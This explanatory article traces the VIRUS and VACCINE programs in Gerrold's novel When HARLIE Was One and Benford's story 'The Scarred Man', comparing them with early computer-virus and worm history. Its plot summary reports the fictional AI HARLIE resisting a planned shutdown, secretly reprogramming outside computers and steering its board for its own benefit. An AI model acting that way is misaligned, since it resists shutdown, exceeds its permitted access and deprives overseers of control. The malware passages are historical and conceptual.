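# The VIRUS and VACCINE programs in David Gerrold's When HARLIE Was One

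## What is the novel about, and what do "virus" and "worm" mean in computing?

*When HARLIE Was One* is a 1972 science fiction novel by the American writer David Gerrold about a self-aware computer and the company that wants to switch it off. In one conversation, the characters discuss a program called VIRUS, which spreads from computer to computer by telephone, and another called VACCINE, which is sold as the cure. Historians of computer security often cite the conversation as one of the first mentions of a computer virus in fiction. Some credit Gerrold with the first use of the word "virus" in this sense, although Gregory Benford had given two programs the same names in a May 1970 story.

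### The novel

David Gerrold is the pen name of Jerrold David Friedman, who grew up in Southern California, took a degree in theatre arts and began by selling television scripts. One of them became the well-known *Star Trek* episode "The Trouble with Tribbles" (1967). SF Encyclopedia's entry *Gerrold, David* calls *When HARLIE Was One* perhaps his best-known work, but criticizes its "air of profundity not wholly justified by the content".

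Gerrold was 28 when the novel came out. He had developed it from stories in *Galaxy* magazine, and two American publishers issued it in 1972, Nelson Doubleday in hardback and Ballantine in paperback. It did well with other writers and with fans. SFWA's *When Harlie Was One*, on the site of the writers' association that gives the Nebula Awards, records a nomination for best novel of 1972. The Hugo Awards' *1973 Hugo Awards*, the official list for the field's other main prize, includes it among six finalists for best novel and names Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves* as the winner. Gerrold's novel probably came second, since Fancyclopedia's *1973 Best Novel Hugo* lists it second and reports that the convention published the order of only the first three places.

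In 1988 Gerrold published a rewritten version, *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One (Release 2.0)*. According to SF Encyclopedia, it tells the story better and updates the technology, but does little to improve the portrayal of the machine mind. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991) remarked in a footnote to *The Internet Worm Incident* that the new edition leaves out the VIRUS subplot entirely. Terence Eden (2022), in *Book Review*, credited the novel with influencing the concept of computer viruses, but he had only the revised version and wanted to read the original.

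Money is central to the plot. HARLIE (in 1972, short for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents) is the first computer that can program itself and is self-aware. David Auberson, a research psychologist, is its mentor, and Don Handley is the engineer who designed it. According to George Novotny's *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), the two men first try to find out why HARLIE keeps lapsing into strange poetry. Auberson realizes that the machine is trying to understand human irrationality. HARLIE then asks him what human beings are for, and he has no answer.

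Meanwhile, two of the company's directors have been reviewing how much HARLIE costs. Carl Elzer, the newest board member, suggests shutting HARLIE down and selling the parts, and the chairman, Dorne, is inclined to agree. They tell Auberson to prove that the machine can turn a profit, though they have already made up their minds. Auberson also discovers that HARLIE has been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them, and secretly writing to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose process made HARLIE possible. Auberson and Handley begin to wonder whether anyone controls it.

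HARLIE responds to the demand for profit by proposing a new device called the G.O.D. machine (Graphic Omniscient Device), which would give HARLIE access to all knowledge. The proposal takes up 180,000 feet of printer paper. At the decisive board meeting, Kroft turns out to be a major shareholder and bullies the directors into accepting it. Auberson learns only afterwards that the new machine will mainly benefit HARLIE, which has been steering events from the start.

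Reviewers differ slightly on why the directors want to shut HARLIE off. Novotny's summary puts cost first. A 2019 blog review with the same title as his, *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, puts more weight on fear. In its account, HARLIE has to make money, finds a way to do so by controlling other computers, and so frightens the people who demanded the money. Either way, the novel assumes that a program in one building can access a computer in another and change what it does, and VIRUS depends on the same assumption.

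VIRUS takes up very little of the book. Novotny summarizes the whole plot, including the romance that HARLIE arranges between Auberson and Dorne's secretary, without mentioning VIRUS, and SFWA's synopsis doesn't mention it either. Most of the novel is talk between Auberson and HARLIE about art, reason and what counts as human. Eden found the amount of dialogue a little tedious. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* groups the novel with stories about machines that become conscious, such as Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world's telephone network comes alive.

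### Computers on the telephone around 1970

In 1970, computers were expensive, and many people had to share each one. In the older arrangement, users handed in their jobs and waited, sometimes for hours, for the results. With time-sharing, which was newer, many people sat at terminals connected to one computer, which switched among them so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. The terminal was often a teleprinter, an electric typewriter that could send and receive characters over a wire.

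That wire could be an ordinary telephone line. Telephone lines carry sound, so each end needed a modem, a device that turns data into tones and back. The Computer History Museum dates the modem to 1949, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Businesses could lease modems from AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, from 1958, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. The first fast models needed dedicated lines because their way of encoding data could not tolerate the noise on ordinary ones. The Bell 103, which AT&T designed for ordinary lines, sent up to 300 bits, or about 30 characters, per second. At that rate, a program of 18,000 characters would take ten minutes to cross the country. This was slow but practical, though noise could still garble a character on the way, a possibility Gerrold uses in the novel.

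The auto-dial link, which matters for the novel, let a computer place a call itself, without a person dialling. AT&T rented out a device for this, the 801 automatic calling unit, and was still revising its documentation in August 1971, the date on AT&T's *Data Auxiliary Sets 801C3 and 801C4* (1971). Computer makers sold the interfaces to connect it. DEC's *DN11 Automatic Calling Unit Interface Manual* describes one such interface for the PDP-11, a popular small computer. A program on the PDP-11 could have the calling unit dial any number in the direct-dial long-distance network, and a modem then carried the data.

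The section *Automatic Calling Unit (ACU)* in a manual for another computer, the DATANET-30, describes a call step by step. The program requests a call, and the unit gets a dial tone. The program supplies the digits, and the unit dials them and waits for the other end to answer. When it detects the answer signal, it transfers the line to the modem. If the call fails, a timer notifies the program, which can then try again or try a different number.

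A programmer could put those steps in a loop and leave the computer telephoning all night, unattended. A time-sharing computer that answered would have had trouble telling a person at a keyboard from another computer sending the same characters. Steven Bellovin, a network security researcher at AT&T, described Gerrold's program on a mailing list as a virus that spread by autodialler, adding "well, this was 1972". The internet did not exist yet. Its ancestor, the ARPANET, connected a small number of research sites, whereas the telephone network reached almost every computer that had a modem.

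This equipment was not enough for a program to spread by itself. A connection only carries characters, and the computer at the far end has to accept them as a program and run it. Time-sharing systems commonly asked callers for an account name and password first, so a self-spreading program would need a way to get past the login.

### Viruses and worms

In everyday speech a "virus" is any harmful program. Specialists mean something narrower, and the narrow meaning goes back to Fred Cohen, who in 1983 was a graduate student at the University of Southern California. Cohen describes the occasion in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984). On November 3, 1983 he thought of an experiment to present at a weekly seminar on computer security, and Len Adleman, his advisor, thought of the name "virus". (Adleman is also the A in RSA, the encryption method.)

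In *Computer Viruses* (1987), the journal version of his work, Cohen settled on defining a virus as a program that can infect other programs "by modifying them to include a ...". The copies may differ from the original, but the essential point is that a virus changes programs that already exist.

Cohen illustrated this with a toy virus, V, a few lines long. Suppose that someone runs a program to which V has already attached itself. Then:

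1. V picks a program file at random and looks at its first line. If the line is 1234567, V's own mark, the file already has a copy, and V picks another.
2. When it finds a clean file, V copies itself onto the front, mark included.
3. V checks whether some condition holds, for example that a certain date has passed. If so, it does whatever damage its author chose.
4. V lets the original program run as usual.

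The user sees the program they asked for, after a slight delay. The same thing happens the next time somebody runs the newly infected file. If that person is a different user, V now has access to their files too, so it spreads wherever people share programs.

The real experiment worked the same way. Cohen wrote the virus in eight hours on a VAX 11/750, a shared computer running the Unix operating system. With the administrators' permission, he hid it at the front of a new program called vd, which drew diagrams of the file system, and announced vd on the system's bulletin board. He did no damage and carried out each infection by hand to keep control of it. In each of five trials, the virus gained every privilege on the system in under an hour. The average time was under thirty minutes, and the shortest was under five. Cohen had expected the virus to succeed, but not so quickly. His later measurements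 suggest it may have been so fast because administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them, and a virus has the powers of whoever runs it. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments.

Cohen called this "the first virus", but by his own definition it probably was not. Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) cites such programs on Apple II computers from as early as 1980, including Elk Cloner, which entered general circulation, though their creators did not call them viruses. Cohen and Adleman supplied the technical term and backed it with a definition and an experiment.

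Spafford defines a worm as a program that "can run independently" and can send a complete working version of itself to other machines. He defines a virus as a piece of code that adds itself to other programs and does nothing until one of those programs runs.

His example of a worm was the one that hit the internet on the evening of November 2, 1988. It consisted of a main program and a 99-line starter program. From an infected computer, the main program looked up which other machines it could reach and tried several ways in, including guessing passwords and exploiting a flaw in the mail software. When one worked, it sent over the starter, which the target machine compiled and ran. The starter then connected back to the first computer and fetched the rest of the worm. The worm infected thousands of machines, and some stopped working because so many copies were running at once. It did not alter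 the programs already on those machines. An administrator could stop and remove it as a separate program, though it could return through the same hole, whereas deleting V means repairing every file it has attached itself to.

Neither definition requires a program to do harm. Cohen sketched a virus that would ask permission and then compress the programs it infected, to save disk space. The first programs called worms, which John Shoch and Jon Hupp built at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, delivered mail and shut off idle workstations. Spafford thought intent was a poor basis for naming programs, since people often cannot agree on what a program's author intended or even on whether the program did damage.

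The boundary between viruses and worms has never been fully clear. Eichin and Rochlis, two other analysts of the 1988 program, called it a virus because they saw the whole internet as the host and each computer as something like a cell. Spafford replied that computing people should not need an advanced degree in biology to use their own vocabulary, which seems fair. Cohen wrote in his 1987 paper that programs that only spread through networks, including the Xerox worm, do not infect anything and so are not viruses. Yet Spafford complained that Cohen's formal definition covers anything able to reproduce itself, even ordinary file-transfer programs. Most specialists kept Cohen's plain-language definition, under which a virus modifies other programs, and Spafford wrote in 1994 that the VIRUS in Gerrold's novel does not meet it.

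## How do the VIRUS and VACCINE programs work in the story?

VIRUS comes up in the novel because HARLIE has been reprogramming computers outside the company. A colleague, probably Handley, asks Auberson whether he remembers a program called VIRUS. Auberson vaguely remembers it as some kind of computer disease or malfunction.

Parikka (2004), in *Aidsia, aivoja, rakkauden tunnustuksia ja mustia kostajia*, a Finnish cultural history of computer viruses, treats the conversation as an explanation of HARLIE's powers. In Parikka's reading, HARLIE can in principle reach any computer in the world by telephone, and perhaps control it, because it has copied the old VIRUS program's method. Parikka adds that Gerrold does not present HARLIE as malicious. This reading fits the scene well, because HARLIE's keepers need to know how a machine in one building could be changing machines in others, and VIRUS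 is a precedent.

### Dialling, copying and erasing

Bellovin (1992), in *Re: Viruses DO belong here!*, a post to an online discussion group, quotes long extracts from the conversation, which he says come from the original version, not Release 2.0. In them, the colleague describes a biological virus as "pure DNA, a piece of renegade genetic information", which gets into a normal cell and makes it produce more viruses instead of its usual protein. He says VIRUS does the same thing. The biology is rough, since real viruses carry their genetic material in a shell and many use RNA instead of DNA, but the comparison is easy to follow if the cell is a computer and the protein is its ordinary work.

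Auberson doesn't follow it, so the colleague explains again in terms of telephones:

1. Someone puts VIRUS into a computer that has an auto-dial link.
2. VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it reaches another computer with an auto-dial link.
3. It reprograms the second computer with a VIRUS program of its own.
4. It erases itself from the first computer.
5. The second computer starts dialling at random, and so on to a third.

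Because of the fourth step, VIRUS moves without multiplying, unlike a biological virus, which makes an infected cell produce many more viruses.

The third step is the hardest technically, but the colleague doesn't explain how VIRUS gets past a login, or why a computer of a different make, with different instructions, could run it. (Benford's 1970 story deals with the second problem by having the program look for a computer of its own type.) Bellovin declined to comment on "Gerrold's level of computer knowledge", but thought the description pretty clear.

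The man who wrote VIRUS also added some extras, which the colleague declines to describe, and then wrote a second program, VACCINE, which cost money. Spafford calls the inventor an unethical scientist and says he planned to sell VACCINE both to cure infected computers and to protect them from infection. The plan is a protection racket, but a poor one as described, because VIRUS never multiplies and so infects only one computer at a time. VACCINE would have had very few customers unless its author released many copies of VIRUS.

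The colleague says that "one of them mutated", which suggests that several copies were in circulation. He blames a garbled transmission, perhaps caused by a faulty telephone connection or a call that ended too soon. Copies began to appear without the order to self-erase, which came at the end of the program. From then on, when one machine infected another, both stayed infected and kept dialling.

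Most random damage to a program breaks it. But if a call drops just before VIRUS finishes transmitting, the new copy is missing only its end, the one part that limited the number of copies. The shortened program still works, and every copy it makes has the same defect. The dangerous version can arise by accident, and it soon outnumbers the original because it leaves a copy behind at every step.

Spafford also says that VIRUS slowed a computer down until it was useless for anything except infecting others, and Parikka says that the programs clogged the machines. The slowdown doesn't appear in Bellovin's extracts, although a computer that spent its time dialling would have less time for its users' work.

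### How fast would it spread?

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the novel. Suppose there are 10 million telephone numbers, 1,000 of them belong to computers VIRUS can infect, and each infected computer makes one call a minute. On average, one call in 10,000 reaches a target, so an infected computer needs 10,000 minutes, or about 7 days, to find one. Sending the program might take another ten minutes, which makes almost no difference.

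The original VIRUS would move about 50 times in a year but remain a single copy. Any particular computer would have about a 5% chance of receiving it in that time.

The mutated VIRUS, by contrast, at first doubles its number of copies about every five days. Growth then slows because more and more of the successful calls reach computers that already have it. If *I* is the number of infected computers, *N* the total number and *T* the 7 days needed to find a target, the number of new infections per day is (*I*/*T*) × (1 − *I*/*N*). This is the equation for logistic growth, which describes anything that multiplies freely until it runs out of room. Starting from one copy, the program reaches half of the computers after *T* × ln(*N* − 1), or about 48 days.

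| Day | Computers with the original VIRUS | Computers with the mutated VIRUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 10 |
| 33 | 1 | 100 |
| 48 | 1 | 500 |
| 63 | 1 | 900 |
| 80 | 1 | 990 |

VIRUS infects few computers in the first month, then most of them within another month. Luck with the first few calls could shift this timing by a week or more.

The colleague says that every computer with a telephone link would eventually be infected. That follows from the arithmetic if nobody intervenes, but somebody surely would, because a thousand infected computers would make 1.44 million calls a day, nearly all of them to people. Every telephone in the area would get a call from a computer about once a week.

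Each computer would also get a call from an infected one about once a week. If VACCINE removed VIRUS but didn't keep it out, users would need to run it again every week, which might have benefited the man selling it.

### Stealing and falsifying data

The colleague then explains that someone could also use VIRUS to get into any computer and take whatever information they wanted, with no chance of detection. They could also have VIRUS change the information in another computer, either to something specific or at random.

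The self-erase order helps a thief because the original VIRUS removes itself from each computer as it leaves, while the mutated version stays behind, where someone could find it. But random dialling is nearly useless for robbing a particular company. Based on the figures above, a single copy would take about 19 years on average to reach one chosen computer.

A longer version of the conversation deals with this problem. Tapiador (2022), in *Malware in 1970s science fiction*, quotes it without naming the edition, though it probably comes from the revised text. The speaker points out that VIRUS doesn't have to dial at random. Its author can give it a directory of other computers' numbers, or have it search each infected computer for further connections. It can also infect only certain machines, or only a certain company's, and report back regularly with what it finds. With a directory, the 7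 days in the illustration shrink to minutes, and the mutated program could infect half the computers in an hour or two.

The speaker calls the most precisely aimed VIRUS programs WORMs. A WORM isn't very infectious. It burrows through computers until it finds the information its author wants, then alters, scrambles or erases it. The speaker considers it a very dangerous weapon, especially against vital installations. Specialists use the term differently, since a worm in their sense need not have a target.

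### Does VACCINE work?

Readers of the novel disagree about how the VIRUS outbreak ends. Spafford says the mutation made VACCINE ineffective. Parikka says the VIRUS programs mutated to escape notice, but VACCINE eventually brought the problem under control.

The lines Bellovin copied don't show which is correct, because they describe the mutation but not its effect on VACCINE. The colleague says that VIRUS "was hell to get out of the system", which implies somebody did get it out, but he doesn't say how.

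Both accounts could be true at different times. If VACCINE recognized VIRUS by comparing programs with a complete copy of it, a version with the end missing would no longer match, and VACCINE would fail, as Spafford says. But the rest of VIRUS would be unchanged, so the programmer could fix VACCINE by having it look for an earlier part, and the repaired version would work, as Parikka says. This is only a guess at what Gerrold had in mind.

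In Tapiador's version, Auberson asks whether VACCINE would work, and the other speaker answers "Yes and no." For every VACCINE one person writes, somebody else can write a VIRUS that is immune to it. The speaker extends this to security in general, saying that one programmer can break or get around any safeguard another sets up.

The speaker offers no proof, but the argument is strong against a VACCINE that recognizes particular programs. Anyone can buy a copy, test a new VIRUS against it, and keep changing the VIRUS until VACCINE misses it. The defender can respond with a new VACCINE, but only after the new VIRUS is out. Cohen later proved something similar about computer viruses. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector reports that it is harmless. Whatever the detector reports about that program would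 be wrong. Parikka cites the virus historian Robert Slade, who counted this permanent limit on protection among Cohen's most important results.

Defence would still have some use despite both arguments, because a VACCINE that stops most versions of VIRUS would slow the spread. In the illustration, even a partial reduction in successful calls would delay it by weeks.

Auberson and his colleague also consider the simpler remedy of not connecting the data banks to the telephone. The objection is that the company needs the connection to move information in and out, and any other way would be too inefficient. This is a convincing explanation of why people accept the risk, but a weaker reason for having no restrictions. The two characters don't consider a partial connection, even though VIRUS needs computers that both answer calls and make them. A computer that only made calls could still send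 and receive data, since a modem connection carries data in both directions, but no infected computer could reach it by dialling. A computer that only answered calls might catch VIRUS but couldn't pass it on.

Tapiador also quotes a description of layered defences. From the third level, a computer runs checksum tests on incoming data and discards whatever fails. A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the data and sends with it, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation to see whether the data changed on the way. At the sixth level, the computer tests files for other kinds of hostile program, called SPORES, PHAGES and PARASITES. At the eleventh, it runs new software in a simulation before accepting it.

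The checksum would have prevented the accident in the 1972 text, because the receiving computer would have rejected the garbled VIRUS. It would not stop an intact VIRUS, which would arrive with a correct checksum. The simulation is better for detecting an intact VIRUS, since it would show the program dialling unknown numbers during the test, although a VIRUS could be written to wait until the test was over.

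### Is VIRUS a virus?

In today's technical sense, VIRUS is a worm. The 1972 lines support Spafford's 1994 verdict that it doesn't fit the accepted definition of a virus. The colleague talks about reprogramming a computer, but never mentions another program that carries VIRUS or that somebody has to run first. VIRUS starts dialling by itself once it arrives. It also doesn't fit a definition by John Inglis that Spafford quotes, because it spreads by making its own telephone calls instead of attaching itself to something that moves between systems, such as a program or part of a disk.

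Spafford's earlier paper complicates this a little. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, from the proceedings of a 1989 conference, he wrote that VIRUS would "infiltrate the system software", and the paper's definition of a virus includes code that adds itself to an operating system. If Gerrold did describe VIRUS infiltrating the operating system, it would meet at least part of that definition. But Bellovin's extracts contain nothing that specific, so the 1994 verdict seems safer.

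Bellovin had questioned the distinction two years before that verdict, in reply to a post in which Spafford traced worms back to John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. In Bellovin's view, viruses and worms are much the same thing at different levels. A virus lives in a program and spreads through a computer, while a worm lives in a computer and spreads through a network. He argued that separate names identify where each one lives but obscure how similar they are.

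Bellovin also classes VIRUS as a worm, since it lives in computers and spreads over the telephone network. He and Spafford disagree about how much this matters. Gerrold's biological comparison favours Bellovin, because the infected cell is a whole computer and nothing corresponds to a host program. Spafford's distinction is more useful to people cleaning up after an infection.

The original VIRUS is an odd case whether it is called a virus or a worm. Inglis's definition also requires a virus to be able to reproduce, but this program erases itself after every copy, so the number of copies never increases. Only the mutated version spreads as people now expect a virus or worm to spread.

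### Which edition says what?

Spafford wrote that the revised edition leaves out the VIRUS subplot. Yet Tapiador quotes the DNA comparison and the random dialling in almost the same words as Bellovin, then quotes the passages on WORMs and layered defences. Either Spafford was wrong about the revision, or the later passages were in the 1972 text and Bellovin didn't copy them.

The evidence favours the first explanation. Tapiador expands HARLIE as "Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine", which is not what the letters stood for in 1972, and he quotes the preface to the 2014 edition. Its publisher, BenBella Books, says that edition reissues Gerrold's 1988 revision. Gauthier, in *Book Review: When Harlie Was One*, also calls it Release 2.0. He reports that in the new preface Gerrold says he has rewritten much of the dialogue since 1972 and advises readers to avoid the original.

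Bellovin's post also suggests that the 1972 text had no passage about programs called WORMs. He quoted that text at length while arguing that Gerrold deserved credit ahead of Brunner, whose "tapeworm" programs had given worms their name. Such a passage would have been his best evidence, so he is unlikely to have left it out.

So the passages on WORMs and layered defences probably belong to the revised text, which probably kept at least part of the VIRUS conversation. Spafford may still have been partly right, because Tapiador's quotations include neither the unethical inventor nor the mutation. Gerrold may have cut the story of the outbreak and kept the explanation of how such a program works. Eden connected the revised version with computer viruses, but he could have known of the link from the novel's reputation. Only a comparison of the two books would settle this and show which edition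 the "Yes and no" exchange comes from. The comparison would need to cover more than one printing of the 1972 text, since May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalled, without a source, that the first printing lacked the virus section.

The dates affect how much foresight Gerrold deserves credit for. Bantam published Release 2.0 in July 1988, according to Author Wars' *When HARLIE Was One (Release 2.0)*. That was four months before the internet worm, but thirteen years after Brunner's novel and several years after the Xerox worms and Cohen's experiments. Parikka notes that a Finnish computer magazine, *Printti*, was already printing advice on protection against viruses in 1987. Tapiador compares the layered defences to measures that engineers designed decades later. Such foresight would be remarkable in 1972, but the comparison is too generous if Gerrold wrote the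 passage in 1988.

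## Was Gerrold the first to write about a computer virus?

Gregory Benford, an American physicist and science fiction writer, published a story about a self-spreading program called VIRUS in May 1970, two years before Gerrold's novel. The two men give different accounts of where Gerrold's idea came from, so it is less clear whether he took it from Benford.

### "The Scarred Man"

Benford's story "The Scarred Man" appeared in the magazine *Venture*. He reprinted it in *The Scarred Man Returns* with an afterword from November 1999, in which he says he wrote the story in 1969.

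The story takes place in Ross City, a smugglers' port under the Antarctic ice. In a bar there, a gambler named Nigel tells the narrator about a scarred submariner called Sapiro. In the 1990s, Sapiro had been a minor executive at International Computational Syndicate (ICS), a computer giant owned mainly by IBM. Over dinner, he and his brother-in-law Garner, a mathematician at the same laboratory, jokingly invented ways to make computers break down, then realized that one of their ideas would work.

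The idea was to steal computer time. A computer would wait until it was in the middle of a customer's job, take five or ten seconds to do the thieves' work, and charge those seconds to the customer. Because the delay was random, the customer would have trouble tracing the loss. But Sapiro and Garner had access to only one or two computers, and they couldn't steal enough time from those to justify the risk. Sapiro decided to spread the nuisance as widely as possible and charge for removing it:

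1. Garner hides the program inside a complicated subroutine, a section of a larger program, where even a careful search would miss it.
2. The program makes the computer dial seven-digit telephone numbers at random, about one every twenty minutes.
3. If a person answers, it hangs up. Computers answer with a special signal, so the program can recognize them, and it keeps dialling until it finds one of its own type.
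4. It tells the second computer to do the same job, charge it to whatever account is running, and accept a copy of the program.
5. Both computers go on dialling.

The story is vague about why the second computer obeys. Nigel first describes the trick as an extra circuit that someone could secretly build into ICS's new machines, which might explain it, but after that he talks only about a program.

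Garner calculates that the program will take five months to reach half of the ICS computers in North America. This is a reasonable estimate, since the logistic equation gives the same answer if about 8,000 of the ten million possible seven-digit numbers belong to ICS computers. But Benford overlooked that a seven-digit call stays within its own area code, so the program would have needed to dial ten digits to spread across the continent.

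Sapiro and Garner then resign and set up as consultants. Programmers notice that standard jobs are taking longer and assume the computers are failing, since random faults usually mean bad hardware. The two men repair the first machine for free and charge enormous fees after that. The repair is quick, so they bring assistants who fiddle with the machine for hours to make it look difficult. Sapiro calls the program VIRUS and the cure VACCINE. A computer that still has VIRUS soon calls a cured one and reinfects it, so the firm never runs out of customers.

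Garner sells the secret to ICS, whose men try to kill Sapiro. Sapiro takes Garner's money and tells ICS where to find Garner. Years later, killers reach Sapiro in the back room of the bar while Nigel is still talking. The narrator, who looks a lot like Garner, thinks "I was free", which implies that he is Garner.

### How close are the two programs?

| | Benford's story (1970) | Gerrold's novel (1972 text) |
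|---|---|---|
| Names | VIRUS and VACCINE | VIRUS and VACCINE |
| How it finds computers | Dials at random | Dials at random |
| Which computers it infects | Those of the same type | Any with an auto-dial link |
| After it copies itself | Stays and keeps dialling | Erases itself, until a garbled copy loses that order |
| What it does | Uses up running time and bills other customers | Could steal, falsify or scramble data |
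| Who sells the cure | The men who planted VIRUS | The man who wrote VIRUS |
| How a character explains it | Wind-up toys | DNA and infected cells |

It is hard to believe that Gerrold and Benford independently chose the same pair of names, the same random telephone calls and the same protection racket of selling the cure. They could well have thought of a computer virus separately, since Benford himself calls the idea "fairly obvious". But the shared details suggest that either Gerrold knew Benford's story or both men drew on something older.

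Benford's racket makes more sense as a business because his VIRUS multiplies from the first call. But his VACCINE is badly named, since it cures a computer without protecting it.

Gerrold added the biology. Nobody in Benford's "The Scarred Man" explains why the program is called VIRUS. The narrator compares it to wind-up toys that walk up to each other and wind each other's springs. He says real toys would soon run down, because none could pass on as much energy as it received. Nigel replies that VIRUS avoids this problem because its energy is computer time that other people pay for. This describes a parasite quite well, but it doesn't mention cells or DNA. The story also has no self-erasure, mutation or theft of data.

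### Where did the idea come from?

Benford traces the idea to his time as a postdoctoral fellow at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California. Researchers there sent each other programs over the laboratory's computers, and these sometimes contained bad code that disrupted other work. Benford realized that somebody could do this on purpose. He wrote a few lines of Fortran, a programming language for scientific work, that told the computer to attach the same lines to programs being sent to a certain terminal. Within hours, the lines appeared in other programs. By the next day they had spread so far that he sent a message telling people what to look for. He says he later did the same in messages sent over the ARPANET to Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory.

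If this account is right, Benford wrote a real virus in Cohen's sense more than a decade before Cohen did, although the program in Benford's story is closer to a worm.

The only evidence is Benford's memory, thirty years later. The afterword reproduces neither the code nor the warning message, and parts of it are wrong. Benford dates his work on the ARPANET to 1969 and says the network was then beginning to link Livermore and Los Alamos, but it made its first connection in October 1969 and had four sites at the end of the year, none of them a weapons laboratory. He also calls Len Adleman "Ken Adelman" and dates Adleman's work on viruses to the late 1970s instead of 1983.

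Benford claims more in his later versions. *Privacy's Yin and Yang* (Sims, 2000) reports that he told about 1,500 people at a software conference that he had written and documented the first computer virus on the government network. In *Catch Me If You Can*, a column in Communications of the ACM, he gives the date as 1969. The experiment inside Livermore is still believable, since it didn't need the ARPANET.

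Benford also says that Brunner and Gerrold "picked up on the basic idea". In a comment quoted by the fan news site File 770, he says he told Brunner about it when they met in 1969. The afterword doesn't explain how Gerrold learned of it, so Benford may be inferring the connection from the resemblance.

Other people in science fiction connected the idea with Benford early on. In *Articles on Adelman and E=mc(2)*, a mailing list post, Bostick (1994) recalled that the characters in Thomas Monteleone's 1975 novel *Seeds of Change* bring down an evil computer with a "Benford program". Bostick was writing from memory and got some details of "The Scarred Man" wrong, placing it in *Amazing Stories* in 1973 or 1974, but he remembered the Antarctic setting and the word "virus". He didn't know whether Benford had invented the idea, and wondered if Benford had picked it up from computer security staff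 at Livermore.

Gerrold gives a different account in the preface to the 2014 edition, which Tapiador quotes. He says he first heard of a program called VIRUS, and of the VACCINE to go with it, in the late summer of 1968, when a programmer told him about them as a joke. Gerrold says he put the idea into "the next HARLIE story" and went further, suggesting that someone could use such a program to extract data illegally. That fits the comparison with Benford, since data theft is one of the elements that appear only in Gerrold's version.

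The two accounts differ on where the names came from. Benford writes as though he made up VIRUS and VACCINE for his story in 1969, while Gerrold says both names were going around a year earlier. The easiest way to reconcile them is that programmers in California were telling the joke in the late 1960s and both writers heard it, but Benford later forgot. The joke could also have started with Benford, if he ran his experiment before that summer and was already using the names. Or Gerrold could have read "The Scarred Man" and misremembered where he got the idea more than forty years later. No known document from 1968 or 1969 shows which explanation is right.

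Gerrold gains less from his account than Benford does from his, because Gerrold credits someone else with the invention. But in his account he still got the idea independently of Benford, and he doesn't name the programmer in the lines Tapiador quotes.

In the extracts that Bellovin copied from the original version of the novel, Auberson's colleague says that a science fiction writer once wrote a story about VIRUS, but that "the thing had been around a long time before that". Benford's is the only known story that fits, so Gerrold had probably read it, or at least heard of it, by the time he finished the book, and the line looks like an acknowledgement. The second half of the line agrees with Gerrold's preface, but he wrote the line decades before the preface, when few people cared who had invented the computer virus.

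This line is limited evidence because the speaker is a character in a world where VIRUS really did get loose, and in that world the program would naturally be older than any story about it. The line makes it likely that Gerrold knew of Benford's story, but it doesn't show whether there really was a joke or, if there was, whether he knew of the story before he heard it.

### When did Gerrold's passage first appear?

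Gerrold built the novel out of stories from *Galaxy*, so the passage might have appeared in the magazine first. In *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2023) reports searching two of those stories for the word "virus". Telltale Books' catalogue page *Trouble with G.O.D.* lists two more.

| Story | Issue of *Galaxy* | Contains "virus"? |
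|---|---|---|
| "Oracle for a White Rabbit" | December 1969 | No |
| "The God Machine" | May 1970 | No |
| "Trouble with G.O.D." | May–June 1972 | No published check known |
| "For G.O.D.'s Sake" | July–August 1972 | No published check known |

The joke's absence from "The God Machine" fits poorly with Gerrold's account. If he heard it in 1968 and used it in the next HARLIE story, it should be in one of the first two. Had it been in "The God Machine", he and Benford would have published in the same month, and neither could have copied the other's printed story. Perhaps Gerrold meant the next story he wrote after those two, or an editor cut the passage, or he misremembered the order.

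The other two stories can't affect Benford's priority, because they came out two years after his. At most they would make Gerrold's first publication a couple of months earlier, since Author Wars' *The God Machine* dates the book club hardback of the novel to July 1972. The July–August issue should be easy to check, because the Internet Archive has the complete text, according to Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, July-August 1972*.

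It is also uncertain whether the 1972 edition contained the section on viruses. May, writing in 1994, recalled interviews in which Gerrold said that he and his publisher had cut the section to shorten the manuscript. As May remembered it, they put some of it back in later printings, after Brunner's 1975 novel had made people interested in such programs. He warned that his memory might be faulty and proposed checking whether the section appears in copies printed before Brunner's book. He planned to unpack his own copy, from about 1972, and to look for another second-hand.

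O'Toole's findings come close to answering the question. He identified two American newspaper articles, from June and September 1973, that use "virus" in the computer sense and were clearly inspired by Gerrold's story. The journalists could not have taken this usage from a passage that was not in print until after 1975. The *Oxford English Dictionary* also quotes the VIRUS conversation under the date 1972.

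This rules out most of what May remembered, but part of it could still be true. The passage might have been missing from the first printing, or from one of the two 1972 editions, and restored within months. The articles also don't prove that every line, including the one about the science fiction writer, was there by 1973, because Bellovin didn't say which printing he had copied. If that line was added later, it could refer to Brunner, as May suggested. Someone could settle this by checking a dated first printing of each edition.

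### First at what?

The word "virus" was used for a computer fault well before either writer used it. O'Toole found it in the November 2, 1964 issue of the *Greensboro Record*, a North Carolina newspaper. A computer had broken down and delayed teachers' pay cheques, and the reporter wrote that people hoped "the computer's virus had been cured". This virus was only a malfunction and didn't copy itself or spread.

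Benford's story has the earliest known program named VIRUS. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, confirmed the line about VIRUS on pages 128–129 of the May 1970 issue of *Venture*, so the evidence doesn't depend on Benford's reprint. Mullins noted that the story uses VIRUS as the name of one program and never as a word for a kind of program. He thought the story deserved at least a bracketed citation in the OED, which uses brackets for quotations that are relevant but not true examples of the sense.

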